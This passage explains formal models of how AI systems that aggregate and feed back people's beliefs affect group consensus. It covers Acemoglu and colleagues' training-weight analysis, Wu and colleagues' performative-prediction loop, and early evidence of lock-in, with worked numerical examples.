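*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin, Ozdaglar and Siderius, adds one AI to a DeGroot network. Beliefs follow the two equations given earlier for an AI with persistence ρ, except that each person i can give the AI a different weight, βᵢ. The AI learns from the average α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where the training weights α add up to one. A group has a higher training weight if it writes more, its writing is easier to find, or the developer deliberately raises its weight.

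The AI's first output is αx(0), the average of people's starting beliefs weighted by α, so it can't bring in a position from outside the population. If everyone starts at 40%, everyone stays at 40%. The AI does change how much each person's starting belief counts.

If ρ and every β lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the human network meets the usual conditions for agreement, everyone reaches the same belief:

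consensus = (α + zT) x(0) ÷ (1 + z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ), where z = (1 − ρ) α [I − (I − B)T]⁻¹

B is the diagonal matrix of the βs, and each zᵢ is person i's influence divided by the AI's. The formula averages the AI's first output, αx(0), with people's beliefs after one round of talking, Tx(0), weighted by those influences. If all the βs are equal, the zs add up to (1 − ρ)/β, so the AI's influence is β/(β + 1 − ρ), as before.

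The paper evaluates a consensus by its *learning gap*, its distance from the plain average of everyone's starting beliefs. The plain average is the best available estimate because the model assumes that starting beliefs are independent and equally well informed.

### A majority and a minority

Suppose a majority is twice the size of a minority, and two people from the same group are five times as likely to be tied as two people from different groups. The paper calls this ratio homophily, h. A majority member then has 11 ties for every 7 that a minority member has, because the majority member's own group is larger. The majority makes up 0.667 of the population, but without an AI its influence is (2 × 11)/(2 × 11 + 7) = 0.759.

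Now add an AI with β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, and let α stand for the total training weight on the majority. The last column shows the consensus on the chance of a recession if the majority starts at 30% and the minority at 60%:

| | Majority's weight | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.667 | 40.0% |
| No AI | 0.759 | 37.2% |
| AI with α = 0.6 | 0.685 | 39.4% |
| AI with α = 0.8 | 0.778 | 36.7% |

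The same AI can help or harm, depending on its training data. In this example, it helps if α is between about 0.36 and 0.76, and it helps most at 0.56. This value is below the majority's share of the population because the AI has to offset the extra influence the majority already has. An AI that weights everyone equally (α = 0.667) removes a little under half of the learning gap.

If we treat the AI's first output as its position, its pull is 46%, although its influence is only 29%. The pull is larger because influence measures only the effect of the first output. The AI also applies the same training weights at every update, which keeps moving the consensus in the same direction.

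When both groups rely on the AI equally, the paper proves that an α above π²/(π² + 1) always widens the gap, where π is the majority's size divided by the minority's. For a majority twice as large, that limit is 0.8. Favouring the minority is less predictable. With α = 0.4 and the other numbers unchanged, the majority's weight is:

| Homophily (h) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.696 | 0.602 |
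| 5 | 0.759 | 0.592 |
| 41 | 0.794 | 0.467 |

The AI brings the weight closer to 0.667 only in the middle row. In a well-mixed society, the weight needs little correction, so the AI overshoots. In a very segregated one, the groups exchange so few opinions that little offsets the AI's bias toward the minority.

### Why the speed of updating matters

A developer won't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on the AI. The paper's main theorem is therefore about values of α that reduce the learning gap for every possible β in each group and every level of homophily in a range that starts above 2π and extends beyond 20π. If ρ is below a threshold, these values of α have zero total length, so a developer has no margin for error. If ρ is above the threshold, they include an interval.

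The paper's proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5, but it can be much higher. If the majority is twice the minority's size and homophily can be anywhere from 5 to 41, the proof's formulas give a threshold of about 0.98, so the AI would have to give current beliefs less than about 2% of the weight in each update.

The paper's explanation is that a fast AI learns from beliefs that the network has already distorted, and then feeds the distortion back to people. But this matters only if the groups rely on the AI to different degrees. If they rely on it equally, an AI that weights everyone equally always narrows the gap in the two-group model, at any speed and any level of homophily. Here is the majority's weight at h = 5 with such an AI, if its users give it a weight of 0.2:

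| Who uses the AI | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.716 | 0.690 | 0.670 |
| Only the majority | 0.697 | 0.683 | 0.669 |
| Only the minority | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.690 |

The only one of these AIs that does harm is the fast one used only by the minority. Minority members give just 29% of their social weight to the majority, but the AI gives the majority two-thirds of its training weight. Consulting it therefore exposes them to more of the majority's views without exposing the majority to more of theirs. A slow AI avoids this problem because it keeps most of its first output, which was a fair average of people's beliefs before discussion could distort them.

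### Slow updating also preserves a bad start

Slow updating gives the AI's first output more influence, whatever that output is. This is why it helps in this model and why it was dangerous for an AI with its own position. At β = 0.2, the first output's influence rises from 29% at ρ = 0.5 to 95% at ρ = 0.99.

In the recession example, suppose everyone uses the AI and it weights everyone equally, so that its first output would be 40%. Compare that with an AI whose developer has, perhaps by accident, raised the first output to 50%:

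| AI persistence (ρ) | Consensus if the AI starts at 40% | Consensus if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 41.4% |
| 0.9 | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| 0.99 | 39.9% | 49.4% |

Without an AI, the consensus would be 37.2%, which is 2.8 points too low. The slowest AI almost eliminates this error if it starts as a fair average, but if its starting position is tilted upward by more than 3 points, the error is larger than with no AI. At ρ = 0.5, the tilt would have to exceed about 15 points before the error was larger than with no AI. A developer should therefore favour slow updating only if it has good reason to think the AI's starting position is fair.

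The theorem also assumes that people keep no weight on their own starting views. If they keep any, the AI's speed of updating, set by ρ, affects only how long beliefs take to settle, not where they settle. Beliefs can settle only when the AI's output equals the average of its users' beliefs weighted by α, and that condition is the same for every ρ below 1. The training data still determine whether the AI helps. With λ = 0.3, h = 5 and β = 0.2, the majority's weight in the population's average belief is 0.710 without an AI, 0.682 with α = 0.6 and 0.725 with α = 0.8.

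### Several local AIs or one global AI

The last part of *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* considers two groups, each with first-hand information about only one of two topics. Each topic has a local AI that learns only from the group that knows about it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the local AIs improve learning on both topics compared with no AI, and that replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

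For example, with the same two groups and ρ = 0.5, suppose people give a weight of 0.2 to their own group's local AI and 0.1 to the other group's. The table shows the weight of the informed group's beliefs in the consensus on each topic, which would ideally be 1.

| | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| One global AI (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) | 0.685 | 0.315 |
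| Two local AIs | 0.856 | 0.509 |

A global AI uses the same α for both topics, so the majority's weight is the same on both. The two numbers in its row must therefore add up to 1, while the local AIs' numbers always add up to more than 1. So a global AI can match the local AIs on one topic only by doing worse on the other.

This argument against a global AI depends on two strong assumptions. First, the AI uses the same training weights for every topic. A large assistant could plausibly learn medicine mostly from medical writing and farming mostly from farmers, which would make it more like a collection of local AIs. Second, people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and others average that zero in as if it were informed. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, such people say nothing until they hear an opinion. Under that rule, the informed group would have all the weight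 even without an AI, so local AIs would have no imbalance between the groups to correct.

### A platform that predicts each person accurately

Wu and colleagues analyse a platform that gives each person a separate prediction. They combine the Friedkin-Johnsen model with *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In their model, each person has an innate opinion that never changes. The loop has three steps:

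1. Each person forms a starting opinion, with a weight of β on the platform's prediction and 1 − β on their innate opinion.
2. People talk to one another for a number of rounds, keeping a weight of λ on that starting opinion.
3. The platform observes where each person ends up, and uses that as its next prediction for them.

Suppose two friends have innate opinions of 20 and 80, and λ = 0.5. If they talk until their opinions settle, they reach 40 and 60. The platform then predicts both opinions correctly. With β = 0.5, the first friend begins the next cycle at 30, halfway between 20 and 40, and the second begins at 70. This time their conversation brings them to 43.3 and 56.7. After more cycles they settle at 44 and 56.

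The platform told each friend only what that friend already thought, yet the gap between them shrank from 20 points to 12. The predictions carried each compromise into the next cycle, so the friends started closer together every time. The final gap depends on β:

| Weight on the prediction (β) | Final gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Approaching 1 | 0 |

The platform changes how much people disagree, but their average opinion stays at 50 throughout. Wu and colleagues prove that this holds in any connected network where everyone has the same number of ties, the same λ and the same β. They also prove that if each person's λ is strictly between 0 and 1, opinions in any connected network approach consensus as β approaches 1 for everyone, whereas without the platform the same people would go on disagreeing.

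The result depends on which weights people reduce to make room for the prediction. In this model, they reduce only the weight on their innate opinion. If they instead updated once per round and reduced the weights on their innate opinion and their friends' opinions by the same proportion, an accurate prediction would slow the change in their opinions but not affect where they end up. The completely sycophantic assistant described earlier works in this second way.

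Unlike the heaviest users of that assistant, who gain influence, the heaviest users of Wu and colleagues' platform lose it. If people keep no weight on their starting opinions while they talk, and ties are balanced, the consensus is an average of everyone's innate opinions, each weighted by that person's 1 − β. For example, if half the population has β = 0.8 and an innate opinion of 20, and the other half has β = 0.2 and an innate opinion of 80, they agree on 68 instead of the simple average of 50. So even a perfectly accurate platform can move the average if some people rely on it more than others.

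### Influence between people who never talk

A platform often has to guess the opinions of people it knows little about. Wu and colleagues consider a platform that observes some people's opinions and predicts the average of those opinions for everyone else. If an unobserved person gives no weight to their peers but a weight of 0.2 to the platform's prediction, a 10-point rise in the observed average moves that person 2 points. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary by two of the paper's authors, gives the example of a shopper who views five products on Amazon and buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day may then get a recommendation for that laptop.

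The loop can also amplify deliberate steering. Suppose ten people all listen to one another equally, with λ = 0.3 and innate opinions of 0. The platform always predicts an opinion of 100 for one of them, who gives the platform a weight of 0.5. A second person ignores the platform. This second person's opinion ends up at 3.6 if the other eight also ignore the platform, but at 5.4 if those eight give it a weight of 0.5, even when its predictions for them are perfectly accurate. The accurate predictions help preserve the shift that the eight picked up from the steered person.

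An experiment that holds the platform fixed would miss this extra effect. This is another reason short experiments on individuals might underestimate a widely used AI's effect on a population.

Wu and colleagues also simulated the loop on a network of 2,163 people from the social network Pokec, and estimated their innate opinions from what they had written about smoking in their profiles. They compared perfect prediction with a plain average, a linear regression and a small neural network, each trained on 80% of the people. Over 30 rounds of retraining, the variance of opinions fell to nearly zero with all four methods. But when they tested influence on a person who ignored their peers, the neural network sometimes produced opinions that diverged with no clear trend.

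The network and profiles were real, but the changes in opinion were all simulated. People's β averaged about 0.9, far above the roughly 0.02 per eight weeks implied by the experiment with covert arguments. At β = 0.02, the two friends would end up 19.7 points apart instead of 20. The loop could still matter on a platform that people use constantly, but these simulations don't show that it has a large effect at realistic levels of reliance.

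### How closely the loops match real assistants

Developers train an assistant on huge amounts of text and then adjust how it answers, so it usually has a position before its first user asks anything, rather than starting as a neutral average of its users. In the Swiss comparison of 66 models, Chinese and Western models had similar political positions, which also fits poorly with the idea that each model averages its own users' beliefs. A more realistic belief-averaging model would combine a starting position ν with training weights α, as in the example where the AI started at 50%.

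The training weights also apply to text, which can poorly reflect what people believe. Someone who posts every day may have more influence than thousands of people who never post, and text can remain online long after its author has changed their mind. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* allows for unequal representation, but it assumes the AI observes everyone's current belief without error.

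The value of ρ depends on the question. Suppose a developer retrains its assistant once a year, and new text contributes a tenth of the new model's answer to some question. If a round is eight weeks, ρ is about 0.984. With β = 0.02 and no anchoring, the AI's starting position has an influence of about 55%. When asked about a current event, an assistant that searches the web may base its answer on what people wrote that morning, which makes ρ close to zero. We therefore can't infer how quickly an assistant responds to its users from its retraining schedule alone.

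AI-generated training text makes an AI more persistent. If a share g of the new material repeats the AI's present position, its effective persistence is ρ + (1 − ρ)g. With ρ = 0.5, β = 0.2 and g = 0.24, persistence rises to 0.62 and the AI's influence rises from 29% to 34%. This is only a rough illustration. The value of g is based on the estimate of one page in four, which covers text from many models on every subject, and developers can filter what they train on.

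Wu and colleagues' loop fits a recommendation system better than a chat assistant. A shop or video site constantly predicts what each person will like and shows it to them, while an assistant mostly answers questions and gives many people similar answers. An assistant fits the loop better if it remembers a user's views from earlier conversations and repeats them back, but it also adds facts and arguments the user has never heard.

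There is some early evidence of a loop in real use. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. One would expect this pattern if each new version had learned from recent users and then narrowed what people wrote about.

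The evidence for that explanation is weak. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides having newer training data, and people can write about fewer topics without changing their beliefs about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. For instance, a company could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes recent conversations, randomly assign whole communities to one or the other, and track what people believe.
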